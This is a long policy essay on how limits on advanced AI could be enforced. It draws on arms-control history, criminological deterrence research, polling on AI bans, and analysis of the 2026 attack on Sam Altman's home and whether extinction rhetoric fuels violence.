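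Western governments had suspicions about the programme but knew little about its scale until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. This weakens the hope that whistleblowers would expose a secret AI project. At the 0.5 per cent annual rate assumed earlier, 20,000 employees would have produced about 100 whistleblowers a year. But that calculation treats people's decisions as independent, and in a police state fear of the police can deter all of them at once.

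Inspectors might have missed the programme too. The equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence quickly. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

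Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the inspectors confirmed the destruction of all of it by July 2023. Comparing the two conventions does not isolate the effect of inspections, because chemical stockpiles are bulky and easier to count than bacteria, the Cold War had ended, and most armies had lost interest in gas. Still, without inspectors, none of these governments could have known that the others were destroying their weapons.

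Syria exposed the limits of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. After the United States threatened to bomb, Syria joined the convention within weeks and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which years of diplomacy had not achieved. But Syria had not declared everything. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing about 90 people, and OPCW investigators later blamed it for several other attacks. In 2017 Russia used its veto to end a separate UN investigation into who was responsible. American missile strikes in 2017 and Western strikes in 2018 punished the government without revealing its remaining stocks. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might need checking.

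Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's toughest provision, a member can demand an inspection of another member at short notice. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, so MIRI's draft treaty relies on a kind of inspection that governments have been unwilling to try.

Both conventions also require their members to outlaw these weapons at home, so the police and the courts deal with individuals who break the ban. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The cult had already killed people with sarin in another city nine months earlier, but police did not raid its buildings until two days after the subway attack. They eventually arrested its leaders. Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until the month after the attack, and the obvious remedy for this kind of deliberate misuse was to have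 such a law and make arrests earlier.

### How far AI resembles these weapons

Large data centres are at least as easy to see as enrichment plants, but inspecting them would also reveal secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates the problem with the 1963 negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check whether underground tremors were earthquakes or explosions, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

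Daley expects AI to make this problem worse, because better analysis would let inspectors detect more cheating but also infer more about everything else they saw. He also warns against taking the comparison with nuclear treaties too far. Some of those treaties worked because both sides accepted that neither could win. A government that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly would not have that reason to accept monitoring.

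Physical materials are easier to control than software. A state that wants a second bomb has to produce more uranium or plutonium, whereas anyone with a finished AI model can copy it. If inspectors cannot find 440 kilograms of uranium after an airstrike, they would have even less chance of finding every copy of a model. The nuclear record is therefore more relevant to preventing the training of a dangerous model than to recovering one that already exists.

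Commercial demand also separates AI from these weapons. The biological and chemical weapons conventions ban the weapons but leave medicine and the chemical industry alone. A limit on large training runs would stop products that people want to buy, so companies would have much more reason to fight it. Trade can also help enforcement. Miller finds that civilian nuclear energy programmes make secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more costly. A country whose economy relied on imported AI chips would similarly have a lot to lose by breaking the limit.

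That kind of pressure works on countries that depend on others. The NPT mainly stopped new countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and no great power has yet given up its own under a treaty. A ban on superintelligence would have to restrain the United States and China first. The history of non-proliferation offers more evidence that a third country could be kept from joining the race than that the two leaders could be stopped.

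Finally, civilisation survived the nuclear system's failures. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all built the bomb after the NPT opened for signature. If AI misuse leads to severe attacks from which societies can recover, a system that failed four times in half a century would be a considerable achievement. That record would be inadequate if one superintelligence could kill everyone, because humanity would not survive the first failure.

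## Studies of ordinary law enforcement

The history of weapons control contains a few dozen cases at most. Criminologists have much more data, because people steal cars and companies break safety rules every day, and governments record these offenses.

### The risk of arrest and the length of the sentence

In a 2013 review of the evidence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found that people respond to a higher risk of arrest, but that adding years to already long sentences deters few of them. This contradicts Becker's model, which treats the chance of punishment and the size of the penalty as interchangeable. Braithwaite (2018), in *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence*, agrees with Nagin and suggests that one reason is that when police catch an offender, the offender's family and colleagues find out, and many people fear their disapproval more than the sentence.

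Deterrence is hard to measure because prison also prevents crime by incapacitation, as people in prison cannot burgle houses. If crime falls after a legislature lengthens sentences, either effect could be the cause. Researchers therefore look for cases where the threat changes before the number of people in prison does.

Harsher sentences deter some crime, but studies have found that the effect is limited. Florida's courts punish adults much more harshly than juveniles, so the expected sentence jumps when an offender turns 18. The economists David Lee and Justin McCrary found that the odds of committing a serious offence fell by only about 2 per cent at that age, and their data ruled out a fall of 11 per cent or more. An Italian pardon in 2006 had a clearer effect. It released more than 20,000 prisoners, but anyone who reoffended within five years would have to serve the rest of the old sentence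 on top of the new one. Each extra month left on the old sentence cut the chance of reoffending by 1.3 per cent. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years to life for another felony, and one study estimated that even this threat reduced their arrests by only 17 to 20 per cent.

Police presence can have a much larger effect. After a bomb destroyed a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted officers outside Jewish institutions across the city. Car thefts fell by about 75 per cent on those blocks but did not fall two blocks away. The officers were standing guard rather than looking for thieves, so deterrence probably explains most of the fall. The effect is smaller across whole cities. Aaron Chalfin and McCrary estimated that a 10 per cent increase in police reduces violent crime in American cities by about 3.4 per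 cent and property crime by 1.7 per cent, although these figures include some incapacitation.

This gives an AI regulator a reason to spend money on inspectors before asking the legislature for bigger fines. But the evidence is mostly about young men who commit crimes on impulse, and a company with a legal department may consider the size of a fine more carefully than they do.

### Companies that break the law

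*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) combined research on whether legal pressure reduces corporate crime. It compared laws, punishments such as fines and prosecutions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and mixtures of these. Of the 25 average effects, 16 pointed towards less crime, but only four were statistically significant. Punishment alone had no consistent effect on managers or companies. The results for regulatory policy conflicted. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found much less offending under more active regulation (by 0.87 of a standard deviation on average), while 18 correlational results pointed slightly towards more offending.

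Mixtures of methods did better, with less offending by both managers and companies. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) reached much the same result in *What Works?*, using 80 effects from 58 studies. They argue that no single method suits all corporate crime because the people and offences vary so much. A manager who has misunderstood a safety rule needs advice, but one who knowingly breaks it to save money needs to fear a penalty, and the same manager may need each for different rules.

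The advantage of using several methods is small. In the 2014 review, its correlation with lower offending was about 0.1, which accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the variation. That figure rested on only eleven results, each from a single point in time, so the lower offending might be explained by agencies that use several methods having more money or better staff. Less rigorous studies also tended to find stronger deterrence. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades such reviews, has high confidence in Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), the reviewers used their own data to warn against averaging results across a category as vague as corporate crime.

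Randomised experiments provide firmer evidence, though on narrower questions. When California's safety agency chose workplaces for inspection at random, injuries at those workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent compared with similar workplaces it did not inspect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. Researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less. Auditors would face the same temptation to misreport if AI companies hired them directly.

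In a second experiment in Gujarat, however, doubling the number of inspections hardly reduced pollution, because the regulator already knew which factories were the worst and saved its harsh penalties for them. The extra visits to other factories found minor breaches that it did not punish, so those factories had little reason to pollute less.

Counting offences can also fail to measure whether a law achieves its purpose. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016), a comment on the 2016 review, notes that governments enforce workplace safety rules more to reduce deaths and injuries than to secure compliance for its own sake. Likewise, an AI regulator could achieve perfect compliance with testing rules and still miss a dangerous model if the tests were poor.

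### Police action against attacks for hire

The closest measured comparison to intentional AI misuse is the market for denial-of-service attacks. Websites known as booters charge $10 to $20 a month to let anyone flood a server or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. They sell across borders and give unskilled customers, many of them teenagers, an ability that once required expertise.

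*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) estimated how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, given the season and the rising trend. It identified five periods when the number fell well below that, and each closely matched a police action, a court case or the closure of a major marketplace. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger international operation that began in December 2022 with the seizure of 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters.

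| Action | Effect on attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | Down 30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a man over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | Down 24% | 3 weeks |
| British police run warning adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth stops in the UK only | About 6 months |
| Police seize the Webstresser booter and arrest its alleged operators, April 2018 | Down 21% | 3 weeks, after a fortnight's delay |
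| American court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, alongside other actions, October 2018 | Down 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | Down 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police in several countries seize 49 addresses, December 2022 | Down 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 more addresses, May 2023 | Little or no change | None measured |

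The two court sentences in the table make court cases look more effective than they were, because others in the same period had no measurable effect. One of these was a two-year term for a 19-year-old whose booter had reportedly launched 1.7 million attacks. According to a summary of the research by Glasgow City of Science and Innovation, the effect of arrests lasts about two weeks. Collier (2021) attributes the weak results of arrests and sentences to jurisdiction, since a customer in one country has little to fear from a court in another.

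Britain's National Crime Agency ran Google adverts warning people who searched for booters (services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee) that such attacks were illegal. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets had been rising through 2017 but stopped rising while the adverts ran, even as attacks on American targets rose faster than before. Growth resumed a couple of months after the adverts stopped. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. Adverts probably work best on curious teenagers who do not realise they are breaking the law, and would do little to deter someone who wants to release a pathogen.

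Enforcement also provoked some retaliation. After Dutch police led the Webstresser operation, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 per cent for four weeks.

The later operation shows how quickly such a market can recover. More than half of the sites seized in December 2022 returned, typically within a day. All of the sites seized in May 2023 returned, typically within two days. The returning sites lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors, and some operators gave up. British police had also set up fake booters to make customers unsure which sites to trust. Even so, Vu and colleagues found that the total number of attacks soon recovered.

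Booters may be an unusually easy target. In slides presenting their work, Collier and colleagues say it is unusual for interventions to succeed at all. They recommend targeting the people who run the servers, whose work is tedious and low-status. A company that sells access to an AI model without safeguards would have similar staff and servers, so police could disrupt it in much the same way. This approach would not work against an attacker who has already downloaded a model, because the model needs no one to maintain it.

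### What total bans do

The United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933, with exceptions that included prescribed whiskey and church wine. Nobody recorded illegal sales, so the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated consumption from deaths, arrests and hospital admissions linked to alcohol. They concluded that drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-ban level at first, then recovered to 60 or 70 per cent within several years. Drinking did not rise sharply when the ban ended, and took about another decade to return to its pre-ban level. Some of the initial fall may have had other causes, because deaths from liver disease had begun to decline before 1920.

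Bans also raise prices. Miron estimated in 2003 that prohibition makes cocaine several times, and heroin at least six times, as expensive as they would be in a legal market. Harsher enforcement of an existing ban seems to add much less. In the 1980s and 1990s the number of Americans in prison for drug offences grew about tenfold, yet the prices of cocaine and heroin fell by more than 70 per cent.

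The effect on violence is more disputed. The recorded American murder rate rose from about 7 per 100,000 people in 1920 to nearly 10 in 1933, and many people blame the gangs that sold alcohol. But the national figures gradually came to include more states, some of them unusually violent. The economist Emily Owens compared states that banned alcohol at different times and found that murder did not rise on average after the bans. There is stronger evidence from Mexico that enforcement can increase violence. Melissa Dell studied close mayoral elections during the campaign against drug traffickers that the government began in 2006. Drug-related killings rose sharply in towns where the president's party narrowly won, compared with towns where it narrowly lost, and some of the drug traffic moved to other routes.

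A ban on advanced AI would be easier to enforce than a ban on alcohol for as long as training needs thousands of specialised chips, because anyone can brew beer in a kitchen. Unlike bootleggers, AI companies are also unlikely to use violence against one another over customers, although they might move to countries that protect them.

Some near-total bans work. Braithwaite points to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Poorer countries received money to help them comply, and American embassies pressed reluctant governments. Manufacturers could also sell substitutes. Narrower AI systems might replace some uses of a superintelligence, but they probably wouldn't provide the military advantage that governments hope to gain from one.

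### Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid

Braithwaite's pyramid is a plan for the order in which a regulator uses penalties. At the base, an inspector explains the problem to the company and agrees on a remedy with it. If the company does not carry out the remedy, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then prosecution, and finally a severe measure such as closing the business. If the company reforms, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should end near the base, because companies know that harsher penalties can follow.

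The inspector might say there will be no penalty this time but a second breach will go to the prosecutors, then ask whether the manager thinks that is reasonable. A manager who agrees will find it hard to call a later prosecution unfair, and people obey more readily when they think the authorities have treated them fairly. This approach also saves money, because a company that expects the regulator to keep escalating may compensate its victims at once, which leaves the regulator free to pursue companies that resist.

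A regulator with few staff can deter more firms by announcing whom it will pursue first. Suppose ten firms can each save $50 million by breaking a rule, the penalty is $200 million, and the regulator can prosecute only one firm a year. If all ten break the rule and the regulator picks one at random, each faces an expected penalty of $20 million, which is less than it saves. Now suppose the regulator publishes a ranked list of the firms and promises to prosecute the highest-ranked one that breaks the rule. The first firm is certain to be punished if it breaks the rule, so it complies. The second firm can see this and knows it would be next, so it complies too. The same reasoning applies to each firm down the list, so all ten comply and the regulator doesn't have to prosecute any of them.

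Police in Boston used a similar idea in Operation Ceasefire. They told gangs that the police could not pursue every offence but would go after every member of the next gang to use a gun. Braithwaite reports that shootings and killings fell by more than 30 per cent, and a review of eleven such programmes found a medium-sized reduction in crime. The method fails if the firm at the top of the list breaks the rule anyway, because prosecuting it would use up the regulator's capacity and the other nine firms could then break the rule without being prosecuted.

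Braithwaite's argument for starting gently draws loosely on more than 50 psychological experiments. He suggests that pressure makes some people give in and others resist, and that mild punishment usually produces more resistance than compliance. Only severe punishment reverses this. He therefore wants officials to keep the severe penalty in the background by explaining the whole system publicly in advance and not threatening particular people.

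Braithwaite uses the term "minimally sufficient deterrence" for using just enough punishment to keep enforcement believable and putting the rest of the effort into detection, support and persuasion. He thinks this would mean releasing most ordinary prisoners but punishing companies more than now. *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (Braithwaite 2022) argues that regulators detect corporate crime so rarely that companies face almost no threat of punishment. He also wants to hold everyone who contributed to an offence responsible, including executives and auditors, though mostly by means other than criminal punishment.

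The legal scholar Karen Yeung argued in 2004 that the pyramid neglects proportionality. Two firms that skip the same test could receive very different penalties because one apologised. Braithwaite replies that equal punishment can be unjust to future victims if a different response would have protected them better. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, hypothesises that escalation works only where regulators can bring the law into line with what people think is right. If engineers thought an AI rule was pointless, each new penalty might confirm their view.

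The most important objection for AI came from Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, who pointed out in 2008 that a regulator may not have time to climb the pyramid step by step if the danger is catastrophic. Braithwaite allows exceptions, and accepts that police may have to kill a suicide bomber who has never offended before. But he wants officers to consider milder options even when they have only moments, because London police shot an innocent Brazilian man in 2005 after mistaking him for a terrorist. An AI regulator's first step could be to order a firm to pause a training run, which is severe for the firm but can be reversed.

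Evidence for the whole system is limited. Braithwaite says a pyramid used against tax avoidance by multinational companies raised about a billion dollars for every million spent, but he accepts that nobody can tell which step produced the revenue. He describes the evidence for minimally sufficient deterrence as "no more than suggestive".

### Violence at the peak

In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite (2014) argues that violence at the peak of the pyramid can undermine everything below it. He rejects, as a general rule, the pyramid's apparent implication that a more frightening peak makes persuasion at the base more effective. That rule would make an armed attack the best final penalty, since nothing is more frightening than violence.

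Braithwaite's main evidence concerns resistance to governments. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Braithwaite reports that nonviolent campaigns with an armed wing do worse than disciplined nonviolent ones, whereas they should do best if the threat of violence strengthened peaceful pressure. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) explain that violence by radicals can bring repression on the whole movement and discourage ordinary people from taking part. They also give examples of radicals who helped. American employers, for instance, began to negotiate over the eight-hour day only after more radical socialist unions had organised.

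The figures are open to dispute. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* (Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin, 2021) discusses Alexei Anisin's challenge to the data behind the comparison. Movements may also turn to violence against the most brutal governments, which would be hard to defeat by any method.

Even if the figures are right, they are fairly weak evidence about airstrikes on data centres. A protest movement's need for crowds, which violence frightens away, only loosely resembles a government's need for other governments to keep cooperating when it enforces a treaty. Iraq's larger, secret weapons programme after the Osirak raid is more direct evidence that force provokes defiance, although it is a single case. Braithwaite does not rule out even assassination as a last resort, and he draws on Nelson Mandela, who opened peaceful routes to change without renouncing violence completely.

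### Frequent offences and rare disasters

All these studies measure offences that happen often. A police operation that prevents 30 per cent of denial-of-service attacks for ten weeks is a success, because each attack it prevents spares someone harm. The same percentage is much less reassuring for a catastrophe. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, the chance over 30 years would be about 26 per cent. Enforcement that cut the annual chance by 30 per cent would lower the 30-year chance to about 19 per cent, and a 90 per cent cut would lower it to about 3 per cent.

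Averages are also a poor guide to the few attackers whom ordinary penalties would not deter. The average response of thousands of car thieves or teenage booter customers cannot show how someone planning a massacre would react.

Governments can partly solve this problem by measuring the steps that come before a disaster. Reckless firms skip tests, ignore warnings and hide accidents, and may do so many times before anyone dies. Regulators can count these offences and check whether inspections reduce them, much as aviation authorities study near misses between aircraft. The method works less well for someone planning an attack in secret, who may commit no detectable offence before the attack itself.

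## Surveys and cases: how catastrophic framing affects opinion and behaviour

Enforcement needs public support as well as inspectors, because voters can replace a government whose rules they reject. People who warn that AI could kill everyone hope the warning will build that support. Their critics worry that it will also make the public accept war, or persuade a few people to attack AI companies.

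### Three answers put to voters

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 1,007 likely American voters chose between pairs of policies. The policies roughly match ordinary coercive enforcement, total prohibition and no enforcement.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
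| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Support for the ban fell from 63 to 21 per cent when the alternative changed from no regulation to standards. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42 per cent of them chose the ban only when the alternative was no regulation. The institute thinks most of the ban's support comes from people rejecting an unregulated industry. In its questions about local data centres, support for a ban also fell, from 57 to 38 per cent, when voters could choose data centres with safety rules instead. A campaigner who cited only the 63 per cent figure would be accurate but could mislead people about what voters want.

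The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the questions. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until research proves that such systems would be safe. Many people who would accept this moratorium might reject a permanent ban. The "no regulation" option still makes users responsible for illegal acts, so it is closer to the a16z position than to a refusal of all force. None of the three questions mentions fines, prison, inspectors or airstrikes, and the 63 per cent who chose a ban were not asked what a government should do to someone who breaks it.

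The questions probably also favour standards. They describe standards as preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control, and mention no costs. According to the institute's report, its central questions included the counterargument to regulation, but these three do not, although several others in the survey do. If voters saw the questions in the published order, they had also just read about cyberattacks, nuclear attacks and loss of control. All respondents received the same catastrophic framing, so the poll cannot show how much the framing changed their answers.

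Another result shows how much answers depend on the form of the question. In total, 82 per cent agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. This policy is close to the ban that only 21 per cent preferred to standards. But people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one offered no alternative.

The institute recruited its sample from online panels that anyone can join, then weighted the answers to match the electorate on sex, race, education, age and 2024 vote. Its margin of error of 4.2 points covers chance variation, but not any remaining differences between people who join such panels and people who don't. In 2023 it paid the pollster YouGov to repeat some of its questions, with similar results, but YouGov also relies on volunteers. Pew Research Center (2026) offers a better check because it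 recruits its panel by drawing addresses at random. In the same month it found 52 per cent of Americans more concerned than excited about AI, close to the institute's 56 per cent, but the two questions differed and Pew's did not cover bans.

The sponsor is not neutral either. According to the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, it educates policymakers and the public about an "urgent need" for action on AI, and it wrote this survey's questions itself. Even so, a lead of 78 to 8 is far too large for a biased panel or a loaded phrase to explain easily, so most voters very probably prefer binding rules to none. The margin over a ban is less reliable, because mentioning the weaknesses of standards in the question might have narrowed it considerably.

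### What warnings of extinction change

Pew has asked Americans about AI since 2021. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023. ChatGPT came out just before the rise, and in May 2023 hundreds of scientists and company heads signed a widely reported statement about the risk of extinction. The trend alone does not show how much ChatGPT or the statement contributed to the rise. The share has since stayed between 50 and 52 per cent, despite three more years of warnings.

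Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments that randomly assigned 10,800 people to read different news headlines about AI. Some headlines described a catastrophic risk, others described present harms such as biased decisions, and others described benefits. The experiments found no support for critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. People worried much more about present harms than about extinction, even after reading apocalyptic headlines. Hoes said in the University of Zurich announcement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

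The experiments provide strong evidence about worry, but they did not test whether frightened readers become more willing to support a ban or a strike. A person can think extinction is possible and still want only audits, as many voters in the June poll apparently do.

Some campaigners doubt that extinction messages achieve much. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that they have not produced sustained public mobilisation. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives, and that warnings about jobs raise concern more effectively. If that is right, catastrophic framing is a weaker political tool than its users and critics suppose, though it could still strongly affect a few people.

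### Would frightened people support a strike?

No large study seems to have tested public support for using force against AI projects. The closest are a few very small online experiments run by one researcher.

In the first study, 42 people from a chat group for readers of a forum about AI and rationality estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on AI. About half first imagined being the American president. In the scenario, a Chinese AI system has begun to improve itself rapidly, and within days or weeks China will put it in charge of its systems, including its armed forces. No better intelligence will arrive in time. The president's advisers call the danger existential and unanimously recommend an immediate strike with every available capability. Of those who read this scenario, 38 per cent authorised the strike.

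That is about 8 people out of 21. With a random sample that small, the true figure for the larger group could easily be anywhere between 20 and 60 per cent. These 21 were not a random sample, and many had probably thought about AI catastrophes for years. The other participants never faced the decision, so nobody can say whether a less frightening story would have produced fewer strikes. The story was also slanted towards attacking, since every adviser favoured it and nobody mentioned nuclear retaliation.

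The people who read the crisis story thought cooperation was more likely than the other group did. They put the chance that the two countries would allow mutual inspections within a century at 28 per cent, against 23 per cent, and the chance of a joint pause at 19 per cent, against 13. The researcher had wondered whether talk of conflict would become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and this result was mildly encouraging, although people who predict cooperation do not necessarily support it.

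Two follow-up experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, measured support directly and found no significant change. In one, which reused the crisis story, 90 per cent of conservatives and 20 per cent of liberals authorised the strike. If about half of the 40 participants read the story, each percentage is based on roughly ten people. The gap is large enough to justify a bigger study, which would need around 370 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in support from 35 to 45 per cent. It should also vary the target, the type of force and the chance of retaliation, because a voter who would support seizing a company's servers might oppose bombing Shanghai.

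A larger experiment on ordinary military targets suggests which kinds of force the public would accept most easily. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 Americans about strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory during a conflict with Japan. Each person judged ten pairs of strikes in a conjoint design, which varies several features of each option at random to measure how much each one matters. The features were the target country, the weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and the number of deaths, described as "some", "many" or "a massive amount".

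The number of deaths mattered most to people, but they also had clear preferences among weapons when the deaths and the chance of success were the same. They preferred cyberattacks, then conventional weapons, then cluster munitions, with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons last. When choosing between a nuclear strike that would probably work and a non-nuclear strike with more moderate odds, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76 per cent of the time.

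A government that wanted to sabotage a foreign data centre might therefore meet the least resistance at home if it used a cyberattack, even one that killed as many people as a bomb. This is a reason for caution, because the public may not notice the first step of an escalation. But the experiment described strikes on a weapons factory during a war. Participants also had to pick one strike from each pair, so their choices show which strike they preferred, not whether they wanted any strike at all. On average, they neither approved nor disapproved of conventional strikes and cyberattacks. Support for attacking a civilian laboratory in peacetime could be much lower.

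Fear of AI may also increase support for its military use. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, analysed a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. After allowing for other attitudes, people who saw AI as risky were somewhat more supportive of its military uses, although the researchers had expected them to be opposed. People who saw benefits in AI were the most supportive. Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country.

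Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity because it is dangerous. That would fit securitisation theory's argument that a warning on behalf of humanity can turn into a race between nations. However, the survey measured fear and support at the same time, so it cannot show that one caused the other. People who follow the news closely might be both more aware of the risks and more convinced that other armies already use AI. Wanting an AI-equipped army is also very different from wanting to attack someone else's AI project.

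### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set fire to an outside gate, and nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old Texas man of the attack and say that less than an hour later he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. Police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).

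Authorities allege that he travelled to the city to kill Altman. They say he carried a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction" from AI, listed the names and addresses of AI executives, and encouraged others to continue his work. Infobae's *El sospechoso del ataque en la casa de Sam Altman* (2026) reports another passage they attribute to him, in which he reasons that if he is going to advocate killing, he ought to set an example and prove he is sincere.

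He has pleaded not guilty in state court to charges that include attempted murder and attempted arson, which carry 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors have charged him separately over the explosives and an unregistered firearm, and the acting federal prosecutor said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes the defence calling the case "a property crime at best". His lawyer says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger from AI, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

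In June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the accused man's hotel to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might be a co-conspirator (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). On 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors would have to show enough evidence for a trial. The man's lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not seeking that in July (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

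### Does talk of extinction contribute to violence?

If the allegations are true, the accused had come to believe the argument that AI will kill everyone and used it to justify an attack, so it is hard to claim that the argument had nothing to do with the crime. But he might have attacked someone else for another reason if he had never heard it. People in a psychotic crisis often build their beliefs from the ideas around them, and a single case has no comparison group.

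According to an analysis written for counterterrorism specialists after the attack, most political violence grows out of an injury people have already suffered, such as a lost livelihood. Fear of extinction concerns a future injury, so it can motivate violence only if someone finds the prediction credible and believes there are no lawful ways left to prevent extinction. Such a person may pick targets for their practical importance, such as key researchers or power supplies, because the aim is to stop the work and not just to punish someone. The analysis also suggests that scholars who say AI developers threaten everyone and governments have failed may be supplying the moral reasoning for attacks on individuals.

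The same analysis acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people feel anxious or aggrieved about AI, and that fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on those feelings. It offers a theory based on older movements and does not test whether the rhetoric raises the rate of attacks. Such a test would be very difficult. If the extinction argument had reached 100 million people and turned one of them violent, an experiment would need about 9,000 times as many participants as Hoes and Gilardi's to expect one such case.

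Yudkowsky and other safety advocates reply that private violence would be useless and wrong. This is a good answer to the charge that the belief implies violence, but a weaker one to the charge that it contributes to violence, because an unstable reader may accept the frightening premise and ignore the rest. The accused may have done so, if his lawyer is right about his earlier peaceful advocacy.

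The idea would persist even if advocates kept quiet, because the heads of AI companies have spread it too. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and after the attack he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". He also suggested that a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker* that week might have contributed to the attack. If so, anger at Altman personally could have been a motive, as well as fear for humanity.

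Other recent violence had nothing to do with extinction. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a local data centre, leaving a note that read "No Data Centers". In spring 2020 people set fire to mobile phone masts because they wrongly believed that 5G signals were spreading the coronavirus. Sympathy for attacks on executives can evidently also grow without predictions of extinction. After a gunman killed the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024, an Emerson College poll found that 41 per cent of voters under 30 considered the killing at least somewhat acceptable, compared with 17 per cent of all voters.

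The counterterrorism analysis gives advocates a practical reason to choose their words carefully. If despair about lawful remedies turns fear into violence, then "this could kill us all, and here is the bill to support" should be safer than "this will kill us all, and nobody will stop it". No one has tested this, but the advice is easy to follow. By the same reasoning, a government that treated everyone who fears AI as a potential terrorist would confirm the belief that peaceful routes are closed. According to the analysis, this would probably speed up radicalisation.

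### Whether violence helps a cause

Evidence from protest movements gives little reason to think that attacks would help a cause. In a 2021 meta-analysis of studies on how outsiders react to social movements, Nima Orazani and colleagues found that nonviolent movements attract more support than violent ones. This is stronger evidence of cause than the comparison of 323 resistance campaigns described earlier, because experimenters can hold a movement's goals constant and change only its methods. But reading about an imaginary protest is a milder experience than seeing a real one, and winning outsiders' sympathy is only one step towards changing a law.

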